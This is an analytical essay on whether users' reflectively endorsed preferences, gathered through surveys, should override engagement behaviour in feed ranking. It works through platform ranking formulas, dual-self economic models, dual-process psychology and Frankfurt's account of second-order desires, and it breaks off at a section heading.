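# Whether Reflectively Endorsed Preferences Should Override Behaviour in Ranking

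## How feeds use behaviour and survey answers

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees on an online platform. Most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely users are to click on, like, comment on, share or keep watching an item. Users do not always approve of their own behaviour. For example, a woman might watch outrage clips nearly always to the end, but say in a survey on the same app that they waste her time. Her viewing counts as a reason to show her more of these clips, and her answer as a reason not to. Some researchers and designers want such answers to carry more weight. The strongest version of the proposal would let the preferences users endorse on reflection override their behaviour.

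### The ranking formula

The main steps in building a feed are much the same across platforms. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed them in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, sometimes millions, to about 500 candidates. The platform scores each candidate, sorts them by score, and then adjusts the order so that one topic or account does not fill the screen.

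Behaviour comes in at the scoring stage. Machine-learning models, trained on records of what users did in the past, estimate how likely this user is to like this item, to comment on it, to share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = (weight × probability of a like) + (weight × probability of a comment) + (weight × probability of a share) + …

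Thorburn and colleagues call this formula a value model. Their example, which the philosopher Brown (2025) reproduces in *Recommended Selves*, gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Because of terms like these, they say that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

The data do not determine the weights. Staff may set them by judgement, or search for the weights that best serve an overall target such as retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop of experts from industry and universities, describes this search as a hard statistical problem with no agreed method. Weights can also be negative, as when someone taps a button to see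 fewer posts of some kind. An engagement-based feed therefore already reflects somebody's view of how much a share should count relative to a like, and adding a survey term revises that view.

### How a few answers become a score for everyone

Likes and similar interactions give platforms plenty of behavioural data. Meta says they "generate billions of examples". Survey answers are rare because a platform can interrupt people only so often and many ignore the question. Ranking also requires answers about items the user has not yet seen. Platforms address both problems by predicting how users would answer.

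Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system, for Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Engineers group the answers into two classes and train a small model to predict them, using inputs that include the main ranking model's predictions of viewer behaviour. The small model can then produce a probability for any user and any video, including users who were never surveyed, and the ranking formula uses that probability as one more input.

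The practice is common. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that they already used surveys about single items, and YouTube has written, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that it trained a model "to predict potential survey responses for everyone". For TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula outright:

final score = (sum of each survey weight × the predicted probability of that survey answer) + other scores

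where the other scores are the familiar ones for likes, follows and the rest.

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so a model trained on the raw answers is biased towards the preferences of those willing to respond. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict whether a given user will answer, and they weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer counts fifty times if the user had a one-in-fifty chance of responding, and twice if the chance was even. This works if the reluctant people who answer resemble the reluctant people who don't, which nobody can check from the answers alone.

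The predictions of survey answers are rough. When Meta's model marks a video as a match, the viewer agrees 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% under the earlier rule of thumb. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which would mean that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. A signal that weak can still improve a feed on average over millions of rankings, but it is a poor guide to what a particular viewer would say about a particular video.

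The platform predicts how a user would answer a survey even if she has never taken one. It bases the prediction on the answers of people who behave as she does, or who share her language, region and device, the inputs that Yu and colleagues identified as most important to their model. The survey term in her feed is therefore partly a guess from behaviour, as the engagement terms are, but it predicts what she would say rather than what she would do.

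### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does, assuming that people choose what they want. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want, for example in a survey about a post. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the cognitive scientist Stafford uses his own taste in music as an example. What he says he likes is his stated preference, and the record of what he listens to is his revealed preference. He adds that economists tend to trust revealed preferences more than stated ones.

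That trust depends on the assumption about choice, which often fails on a feed. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever his reason for stopping. He may enjoy videos like the second, or it may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or he may not have watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him.

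A *reflectively endorsed preference* is one that a person stands by after thinking about it. Often it concerns her own desires, as when she wants to read gossip but wishes she did not want to. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call that wish a second-order desire. People also endorse much of what they do on a feed, so an endorsed preference can match a revealed one. A stated preference, such as a survey answer, is evidence of what someone endorses, but it can be misleading because she may tap a button without thinking or the question may be about something else. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, presents a survey measure, developed at Meta, of whether users intend to come back to the platform. A person can intend to come back for clips that she wishes she did not want to watch.

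Some behaviour is deliberate, and some survey answers are given with little thought. In *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) place signals on two separate scales, one from impulsive to deliberative and the other from inferred to stated. Writing a long comment, for example, is behaviour that usually takes some deliberation, though they concede that it may also be a rant. They say feeds should serve long-term user value, which they tie to users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is close to endorsed preference as defined above.

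### A weight, a veto or an override

People who agree that endorsement should count can still disagree about how much. The mildest proposal adds the predicted survey answer to the ranking formula as one weighted term among others. A stronger proposal is a veto, in which the platform drops any item the user would probably disown and ranks the rest by engagement. Under full override, predicted endorsement determines the order wherever it conflicts with behaviour.

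Suppose the ranker uses the weights 1, 3 and 10 to order two items for the woman in the example. Predicted endorsement here is the probability that she would call an item worth her time. The probabilities are invented.

| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 3) | Share (weight 10) | Engagement score | Predicted endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (outrage) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
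| Video B (explainer) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.7 |

On engagement alone, clip A scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.90 and clip B scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.36. Adding a survey term with weight *w* brings A's total to 0.90 + 0.2*w* and B's to 0.36 + 0.7*w*, so B overtakes A when 0.5*w* exceeds 0.54, or *w* exceeds 1.08. At a weight of 1, A still leads by 1.10 to 1.06, but at a weight of 2, B leads by 1.76 to 1.30.

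The threshold of 1.08 is far below the weight of 10 for a share, but a survey weight near 1 already moves a lot of items because favourable survey answers are more common than shares. An outsider who reads a platform's list of weights therefore cannot tell from their size alone how much the platform values endorsement.

B can also lose its lead when survey answers are only weighted. If A's probability of a share doubles to 0.10, its engagement score rises to 1.40, and at a survey weight of 2 A again ranks above B, by 1.80 to 1.76. A veto on everything with predicted endorsement below 0.3 would remove A however many people shared it, and B would compete on engagement with the other items that passed. Under full override, B ranks above A even if A's engagement score is 14, the highest these weights allow, and engagement matters only where the predicted answers tie or nearly tie. Designers would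 have to choose how close counts as a near tie, and because the predictions are so rough, that choice would affect a large part of the feed.

Platforms have described the mildest version, which weighs survey answers alongside behaviour. Meta gives videos with high predicted interest "a modest boost" and demotes those with low predicted interest. TikTok's formula is a plain sum. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists satisfaction surveys among its signals, along with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Moehring and colleagues also discuss giving more weight to deliberative and stated signals, which they expect to bring feeds closer to users' aspirations.

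### Where the proposal came from

Early recommender systems relied largely on ratings that users entered. The field shifted to behavioural data as it accumulated, and Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, objected that developers habitually ignored what users say whenever it conflicts with what they do. They took an example from a 2014 keynote by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was whether people watched films, which does not distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone addicted to it.

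Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possible readings of a user who says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case the platform does well to ignore what she says and go by what she does. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour reinforce it. They hoped for recommenders that support users' "better selves", for example by encouraging healthier eating or showing fewer "hate-reads". They accepted that behaviour should play a significant part in recommendation and asked for stated wishes to be considered alongside it, which stops short of letting those wishes override behaviour.

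Experience was raising a similar concern at platforms. In 2012, YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by a mix of clicks and viewing time, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Viewing time also proved to be a flawed measure. YouTube explained its surveys by saying that "not all watchtime is equal" and that it did not want people to regret the videos they had spent time on.

In March 2022 Thorburn, Stray and Bengani published an essay on what preferences are in recommender systems. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the essay's thesis that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what she wants, or what is best for her. These are separate claims, because a platform might find out exactly what a user wants and still not know whether getting it would be good for her.

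### The argument in six premises

To get from the woman's survey answer to the conclusion that endorsement should override behaviour, one needs roughly the following.

1. Behaviour and endorsement diverge, because impulse governs part of what people do on a feed.
2. Where they diverge, reflection speaks for the person.
3. There is a definite endorsed preference to find.
4. Surveys measure it.
5. Ranking by it leaves users better off.
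6. A platform may act on it against users' behaviour.

The first premise's claim that people's behaviour diverges from their survey answers is easy to believe. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". That impulse explains this divergence is a further claim, and several researchers have built models of a user with two selves to support it. The same gap would appear without impulse if people answered surveys to make a good impression.

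Ekstrand and Willemsen's first reading, in which the user misunderstands her own desires, directly challenges the second premise. That premise is attractive because it lets us criticise clicks without substituting a designer's values. As Edelman describes the position, people do know best, but their revealed preferences don't settle what they value. He adds that anyone who holds this position needs another source of information about people's values that is nearly as robust and widely usable as choice data. According to the third and fourth premises, such a source exists. Against the third, Brown notes the view among psychologists that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. Against the fourth, Yu and colleagues admit that users may answer at random, and in a working ranker the premise must also hold for predicted answers.

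The fifth premise assumes that satisfying preferences makes people better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) identify this as the standard justification for recommender systems and argue that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation. If they are right, the problem applies to rankings based on surveys as well as those based on clicks. The sixth premise concerns permission. Even if the platform is right about what the woman endorses, she keeps choosing the clips and may never have asked anyone to stop her.

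Giving survey answers a modest weight can be justified even if much of this is in doubt. It requires only that the answers contain some information about what users value that clicks lack, and that reflection should count for something. A veto requires more, mainly that the predictions be reliable at the bottom of the scale, where they remove items. Full override requires a strong form of every premise, because a user's behaviour can no longer correct the ranking when the survey model is wrong about her, as it often will be at a correlation of 0.2.

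## Models of a user divided in two

The woman who watches outrage clips and then calls them a waste of time may be acting on impulse, but this mismatch does not prove it. The first premise needs an explanation of how someone can keep choosing what she does not want. One family of models divides her into two parts, one that reacts to whatever is in front of it and one that looks ahead. Economists developed this idea to explain saving and dieting long before anyone applied it to feeds.

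### The planner and the doer

In his Nobel lecture, the economist Richard Thaler describes putting out a large bowl of cashews before dinner. His guests quickly ate half of them. He moved the bowl to the pantry, and everyone thanked him. The guests were economics students, and their gratitude puzzled them because in standard theory more options are always better than fewer, since anyone can turn down the extra one.

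Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published the planner-doer model in 1981. Shefrin (2025) describes it as the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to individual decisions. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler 1978), the working paper that became the 1981 article, treats a person as an organisation with one planner and a new doer for each period.

Each doer decides how much the person consumes in its own period, always gets more satisfaction from consuming more, and cares about no other period. The planner consumes nothing and cares only about how much satisfaction the doers get. Suppose a person earns 10 in each of three periods and can borrow freely. An unrestrained first doer would borrow against all her future income and spend 30, leaving nothing for the other two. If the doers have the same tastes and the planner gives them equal weight, the planner would prefer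 to spend 10 in each period.

The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. One is a rule that changes what the doer can do, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays a fixed sum. Moving the cashews to the pantry was a rule of this kind. The other is to change what the doer enjoys, which Shefrin and Thaler represent with a parameter that they compare to guilt. As guilt rises, each unit of consumption gives less pleasure, so the doer stops sooner but also enjoys what it does consume less. The planner therefore adds guilt only until a little more would harm the present doer as much as it helped later ones. Rules avoid this loss of pleasure, but they are inflexible and often need someone else to enforce them.

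Much of this model comes from the economics of firms. A bank owner cannot be sure that a loan officer will judge applicants as carefully as the owner would. The owner can make the officer follow a credit score, or allow some discretion and pay for good results. Shefrin and Thaler point out that people manage themselves in similar ways, and offer this as evidence for the model. For example, savers used to join Christmas clubs, which for many years paid no interest, because the clubs made it harder to spend the money early.

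Shefrin and Thaler also distinguish lack of self-control from a change of taste. They imagine a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner and at dinner time prefers meat. His preferences conflict, but nothing suggests that he has given in to temptation. They contrast him with a diner who knows that he always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. Ordering by telephone at three would help this diner by correcting that bias. For the first man, buying fish early makes sense only if his afternoon preference is somehow the right one. A user who asks for documentaries at lunchtime and watches comedy at night could be like either man, and a record of her request and her viewing would look the same in both cases.

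### A feed as a bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the idea of a divided self to feeds. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine. Like the host, the platform in their model wants to make users happy but sees only what they consume. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour rather than from pursuing advertising revenue.

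Each user has an impulsive System 1 and a forward-looking System 2. She sees items one after another, and four quantities determine how her session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to System 2.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- *q*, the *span*, is the probability after each item that System 2 still wants more.
- *p*, the *moreishness*, is the probability that an item appeals to System 1.

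When an item appeals to System 1, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that System 1 will sometimes keep the user there too long.

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. With *q* = 0.8, System 2 loses interest after one item in five, so it wants 5 items on average, or 1/(1−*q*). Each of these is worth *v* − *W* more than the alternative. Once System 2 has lost interest, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. She therefore watches another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average. They are worth nothing to System 2, and each costs her *W* in lost time. Adding the two parts gives

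expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

expected utility = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the second expression is negative, she stays away, and both length and utility are zero. Here are some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
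| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 5/6, sessions double in length and the user's gain disappears. Above 5/6, she stops using the platform. A platform that tracked session length would record steady improvement until she quit without warning, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

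The last row is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. Raising the span to 8/9 with no moreishness gives an average session of 9 items, the same as raising moreishness to 0.8, but utility is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

In this example, the full distribution of session lengths would distinguish the two feeds, because one session in nine ends after a single item on the feed with the longer span, compared with one in 25 on the moreish feed. This does not work in general, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution unchanged. When *v* = 4, a span of 0.8 and moreishness of 0.5 produce sessions that average 6 items and are worth 14. With a span of 0.5 and moreishness of 0.8, session lengths have the same distribution, but sessions are worth 2.

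Some of the model's details matter less than they seem to. For example, System 2 loses interest all at once in the model, while real interest usually fades. Kleinberg and colleagues also worked out a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and users in that version behave in much the same way.

### What the platform can change

A platform cannot set moreishness, span or value directly. It can change features of the content, such as topic, length or style, which affects all three in ways it does not observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of the three that it can reach a *content manifold*. Whether optimising for engagement helps users depends on the shape of this set.

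In the simplest harmful case, the platform can change only moreishness. By Proposition 3.1, the content that maximises engagement then leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as she gets any benefit from visiting, the platform can lengthen her sessions by making the content a little more moreish, so it has a reason to stop only when she is about to leave. With the numbers in the table, that point is *p* = 5/6.

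Moreishness often comes with something users value. A livelier presenter, for example, might make a science video both better and harder to stop watching. Proposition 3.2 models this by letting value rise with moreishness, so that *v* = *v*₀ + *αp*, where *v*₀ is the value at zero moreishness and *α* is how fast value rises. Take *v*₀ = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.8. Utility is 5 with no moreishness and peaks at 6 when *p* = 0.5, where the user watches one unwanted item per session but enjoys the others more. Engagement keeps growing until *p* is about 0.9, when sessions average 13.6 items and utility has fallen to zero. The proof shows that the best level of moreishness for the user is above zero only if *α* exceeds *W*(1−*q*), which is 0.2 here, but the proposition as stated omits this condition.

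So a designer who removed everything that appealed to System 1 could make users worse off. The platform also has a reason to keep some of the engagement signal, because in this example engagement and utility rise together up to *p* = 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when the content that is best for engagement differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without any impulse. Suppose a clear instructional video has a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, while a padded series on the same subject has a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8, and neither is moreish. Users watch 2 items of the clear kind, for a utility of 4, or 5 of the padded kind, for a utility of 2.5. The padded series gets more engagement because users need longer to get what they came for, and System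 2 makes every decision to continue.

This makes low satisfaction with a heavily used feed weaker evidence of impulse, since padding can also cause it, and a remedy for impulse would not fix padding. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) attributes the loss to measurement, arguing that clicks and similar signals are crude proxies for utility and that a system optimising them can leave users much worse off. It proposes recommending some risky items that might prove very valuable alongside the popular ones, which does not require identifying which clicks were impulsive.

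Maximising engagement can also come close to maximising utility, if no content on the platform is very moreish and all of it has about the same average value. A platform would have to find out whether its content meets these conditions.

### What other data could reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey answers to learn when engagement is trustworthy, rather than to rank everything. The platform can keep using its plentiful behavioural data if changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores, but it should rely on those data less if scores fall.

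A platform could learn more by surveying users after each session. In the example with *p* and *q* both at 0.8, expected utility is 1 however long the session lasts, because longer sessions add wanted and unwanted items in equal measure. With a span of 8/9 and no moreishness, a session of three items is worth 3 and a session of twenty is worth 20. Satisfaction would therefore stay flat with length on the moreish feed and rise steadily on the other, even though average session length is the same. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues infer that the content is valuable but also highly moreish. These inferences assume that survey answers at least roughly track System 2's utility.

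The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. A user who wanted 5 items and watched 9 watched 4 unwanted ones, which corresponds to a moreishness of 0.8. But reducing unwanted viewing is a poor goal in itself. Someone who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing, and in the example of the livelier presenter, the best feed includes one unwanted item per session.

The number of people who visit is one clue that needs no survey, because users differ in what else they could be doing. With *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, everyone whose alternative is worth up to 2 per item will visit a feed with no moreishness. At a moreishness of 0.8, that limit falls to about 1.1. People with better alternatives leave, while those who remain stay longer. A platform that tracks only session length among its current users will therefore see an improvement and miss the loss of visitors.

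Design changes can also help show whether content is moreish. A reminder to take a break works like an item that has no value, does not appeal to System 1 and does not satisfy System 2's interest. If one item in ten on the moreish feed is such a reminder, the model's average session falls from 9 items to 8.1, and utility rises from 1 to about 1.9. On the feed with a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, the same reminders lower utility from 5 to 4.4 because they only interrupt the user. If many people leave as soon as they see a reminder, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay can serve as the opposite test. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer correctly judging how reminders and autoplay affect users, and the designer cannot establish that from the data alone.

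Making users choose every item would not necessarily put System 2 in charge. In an extended version of the model, the user picks from a menu of previews, any of which may appeal to System 1. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, a menu of five will include at least one that does 67% of the time. Longer menus also give System 2 better options, so they can help or harm. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user. However, they also construct a case where a longer menu makes her better off and leads her to watch less.

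### What the model takes for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat System 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, though they acknowledge that one could equally describe her as having two inconsistent sets. They also say that they do not rely on the psychological meaning of the terms System 1 and System 2, and that their model owes more to economic work on inconsistency over time than to psychological theories of two kinds of thinking. Their results describe what happens if part of a person's behaviour works against her real preferences. They give no independent reason to believe that it does, or that the forward-looking System 2 should have the final say.

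The row of the table with a moreishness of 0.8 shows how much this choice matters. System 1 is drawn to the four unwanted items, but any pleasure they give is not counted. If each gave pleasure worth 1.5 and that pleasure counted, the session would be worth 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7, more than the 5 the user gets from the feed with no moreishness. Shefrin and Thaler's planner gives more weight to such pleasure, because its preferences are about the doers' satisfaction. It restrains a doer who would spend everything now, because later doers would go without, and it counts the pleasure that guilt destroys as a loss. A ranking that served such a planner would have less reason to remove a clip merely because the user enjoys it on impulse.

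Kleinberg and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the model, experiments in which people who had to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This fits a feed with high moreishness, but it also fits one full of padding or one that people visit mainly because their friends are there.

### Are there really two systems?

Many psychologists doubt that the mind divides neatly in two. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, argued that two-system theories do not define clearly what makes a system separate, and that the evidence for them does not rule out a single system. The theories assign properties such as fast, automatic and unconscious to one system, and slow, controlled and conscious to the other. Several of these contrasts are matters of degree, and a process can have some properties from each set.

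Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) pressed this last point in *The Mythical Number Two*. In the typology they criticize, one type of process is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and the other is the opposite on all four counts. Four features with two values each allow sixteen combinations, but the typology includes only two. They argued that nobody had shown that the features go together in this way, and that many known processes mix them. Scrolling seems to mix them too. Someone may open an app on purpose, scroll with almost no effort, know that she is doing it, and stop at once when the phone rings.

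Defenders replied that the theory does not need the features to line up. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) answered earlier critics by basing the distinction on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes need working memory, whereas Type 1 processes do not and run by themselves once triggered. Type 1 processes are often fast and unconscious, but these features do not define them. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied similarly to Melnikoff and Bargh. They agreed that the neat alignment is a myth but denied that current dual-process theories depend on it.

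This defence is reasonable as psychology, but it does little to support the first premise. We cannot infer whether a person endorses the result of a process from whether the process uses working memory. She may stop automatically at a photograph of her sister and be glad that she did, or think carefully about a cruel reply and later regret it. To conclude that the result of a Type 1 process is unwanted, one has to add a claim about which preferences are hers.

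If the division is only one of degree, part of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument still holds. Suppose a single process weighs an item's immediate appeal against the user's considered view of it, and another outrage clip has an appeal of 3 and a considered value of −1. If appeal gets 20% of the weight, the total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and she stops. If that share rises to 30%, perhaps only because she is tired, the total is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and she keeps watching. Even with a single self, the platform can keep her watching by raising the immediate appeal of its clips, and it cannot tell from her viewing whether the appeal or the considered value kept her there.

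Clicks cannot be sharply divided into those that express the person and those that do not. Survey answers would also be mixtures, reflecting more of the person's considered view than clicks do, but still some of their mood at the time. This fits the scale from impulsive to deliberative on which Moehring and colleagues place signals. It suits a ranking that gives each signal a weight more than it suits an override, which has to treat one side of a line as authoritative.

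Other theories of self-control do without a separate planner. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, describes a person as bargaining with her own expected future motives. If she sees tonight's decision to close the app as a test of what she will do on other nights, she has more reason to close it. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) attributes the rules people set themselves to their imperfect memory of why they acted in the past. Because people judge their willpower from their past actions, a lapse sets a precedent that makes later restraint harder. On either account, a user might sincerely reject a habit of watching outrage clips without objecting to any one of them. A survey that asks about the clip she has just seen could easily miss her objection to the habit.

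### Inferring the reflective side from return visits

If impulse and reflection are hard to separate within a session, the time between sessions might be more informative. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to infer what users value from when they return, without a survey. They assume that a useful session makes a user more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while the effect of a session that appealed only to impulse soon wears off.

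They also object to the way Kleinberg and colleagues' user either visits or stays away, since real people come more or less often. In their own model, each user has a rate of arrival that jumps after every session and then declines. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and use it for events, such as earthquakes, that make further events more likely. The formula is

arrival rate = base rate + the sum, over past sessions, of (*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*))

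where *s* is the time since the session. The term with the subscript 1 belongs to System 1 and the term with 2 to System 2. Each *α* is the expected number of further visits that the session directly triggers through that system, and each *β* is the speed at which the effect fades. The central assumption is that *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂. Suppose they are 2 and 0.1 per day. After one day, about 14% of the System 1 effect remains and 90% of the System 2 effect. After a week, the System 1 effect has practically vanished, while half of the other is left.

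The content of a session determines the two values of *α*. The model describes each item by a list of numbers, and each user by two such lists, one for what she finds moreish (System 1) and one for what is useful to her (System 2). The closer the items in a session match a list, the larger the corresponding *α*. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a platform with enough data on past sessions and arrival times can separate the two effects. It can then rank items only by how well they match the user's System 2 list. That ranking gives likes and viewing time no weight, except that the descriptions of the items may draw on engagement data. It is a full override that relies on return visits instead of survey answers.

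In their experiments on synthetic data, this ranking gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement. The experiments show that the method can recover the two effects in simulated users, but not whether real people's reasons for returning fade as the model requires.

Habit is the most obvious reason to doubt that return visits show what a user values. Someone who has opened an app every morning for a year may keep doing so long after it has stopped being useful to her. Agarwal and colleagues allow for returns driven by short-lived impulses, but they leave out long-term addictive behaviour, in which a user's return may have little to do with how good the visits are. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit out of their model, but they cite recent work suggesting that it may play a major role in overuse. Shefrin and Thaler had already described goods that become more tempting the more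 one consumes them, so that today's doer gets the pleasure and later doers face the stronger temptation.

Habit would bias the estimates as well as add noise, because its effect on return visits fades slowly and the method would attribute it to System 2. If the woman watched outrage clips each morning out of habit, the platform would treat them as useful to her and rank them higher. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) relies on a similar link, since its model assumes that people return more often when they get more utility from what they consumed. The same problem could affect Bakhshi and colleagues' survey of users' intention to return.

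Return visits can at best separate influences that last from those that fade quickly. They don't show which influences a user endorses, since people would disown some lasting habits and happily endorse some short-lived pleasures. To learn that, a platform would need other evidence of what the user thinks of her own visits, and the most direct way to get it is to ask her.

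## Whether reflection speaks for the whole person

The woman's viewing and her survey answer conflict, and both are evidence about her. A platform that ranks by her answer needs a reason to think that her considered view represents her better than her viewing does. The second premise is that this is true of people in general whenever their behaviour diverges from what they endorse on reflection. The best-known argument for it comes from philosophical work on free will.

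### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that second-order desires, such as a wish not to want another clip, set people apart from other creatures that have desires and make choices.

A second-order desire can be a wish to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, though he has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt gives more weight to the *second-order volition*, which is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

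Frankfurt illustrates this with three people who have the same addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything to resist it. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by the craving. A record of their drug use would look the same for all three.

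The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and both desires are his. But Frankfurt says that because the addict wants the second to win, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will. In a later essay, which the philosopher Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt wrote that some events in a person's mind have their source outside him, because he is passive with respect to them.

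If the woman is like the unwilling addict, a platform that keeps showing her outrage clips favours a desire she has rejected. If she is like the willing addict, nothing needs correcting. If she has never thought about it, she has no second-order volition for the platform to respect. Frankfurt allows that adults are sometimes wanton, and idle scrolling is a plausible example.

Frankfurt sets no standard for how well people must reflect. In a footnote he accepts that they may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. His argument is therefore about which desires are a person's own, and it doesn't show that acting on them would be good for her.

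The unwilling addict also proves his commitment by struggling, whereas tapping a survey button takes a user little effort. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), cited by Brown, in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. With no incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. These people acted on a wish about their own behaviour, but they were limiting their time on their phones, and a platform can't infer from those limits which clips to rank lower.

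### Authenticity on a feed

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems. In his account, one part of being authentic is *volitional alignment*, which means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire. Brown concludes that a person's second-order desires make up who she really is, even when she doesn't act on them. On this view, someone who constantly gives in to what she considers bad habits is constantly failing to be herself.

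He argues that today's feeds produce misalignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about second-order desires. In his example, he scrolls past one video (X) and stops at another (Y) for twelve seconds. He lists six incompatible explanations for the pause, which call for different responses.

| Why he stopped at Y | What he would want next |
|---|---|
| He enjoys videos like Y | More like Y |
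| It caught his eye, and he has no considered preference between X and Y | Either |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos a waste of time | More like X |
| It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds a waste of time | Something else |
| His spouse was talking to him | The pause gives no clue |
| He watched it because he hated it | Fewer like Y |

A survey question about Y would only partly help. A low rating fits the third, fourth and sixth rows. Given a low rating, the platform would know to show fewer videos like Y, but not whether to replace them with videos like X.

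The table supports the claim that platforms need evidence besides behaviour, but it does not show that second-order desires should prevail once a platform has found them. Brown relies on Frankfurt's view of the self for that second claim, and even that view gives no reason to depart from behaviour in the second row's case.

### Guilty pleasures that people want to keep

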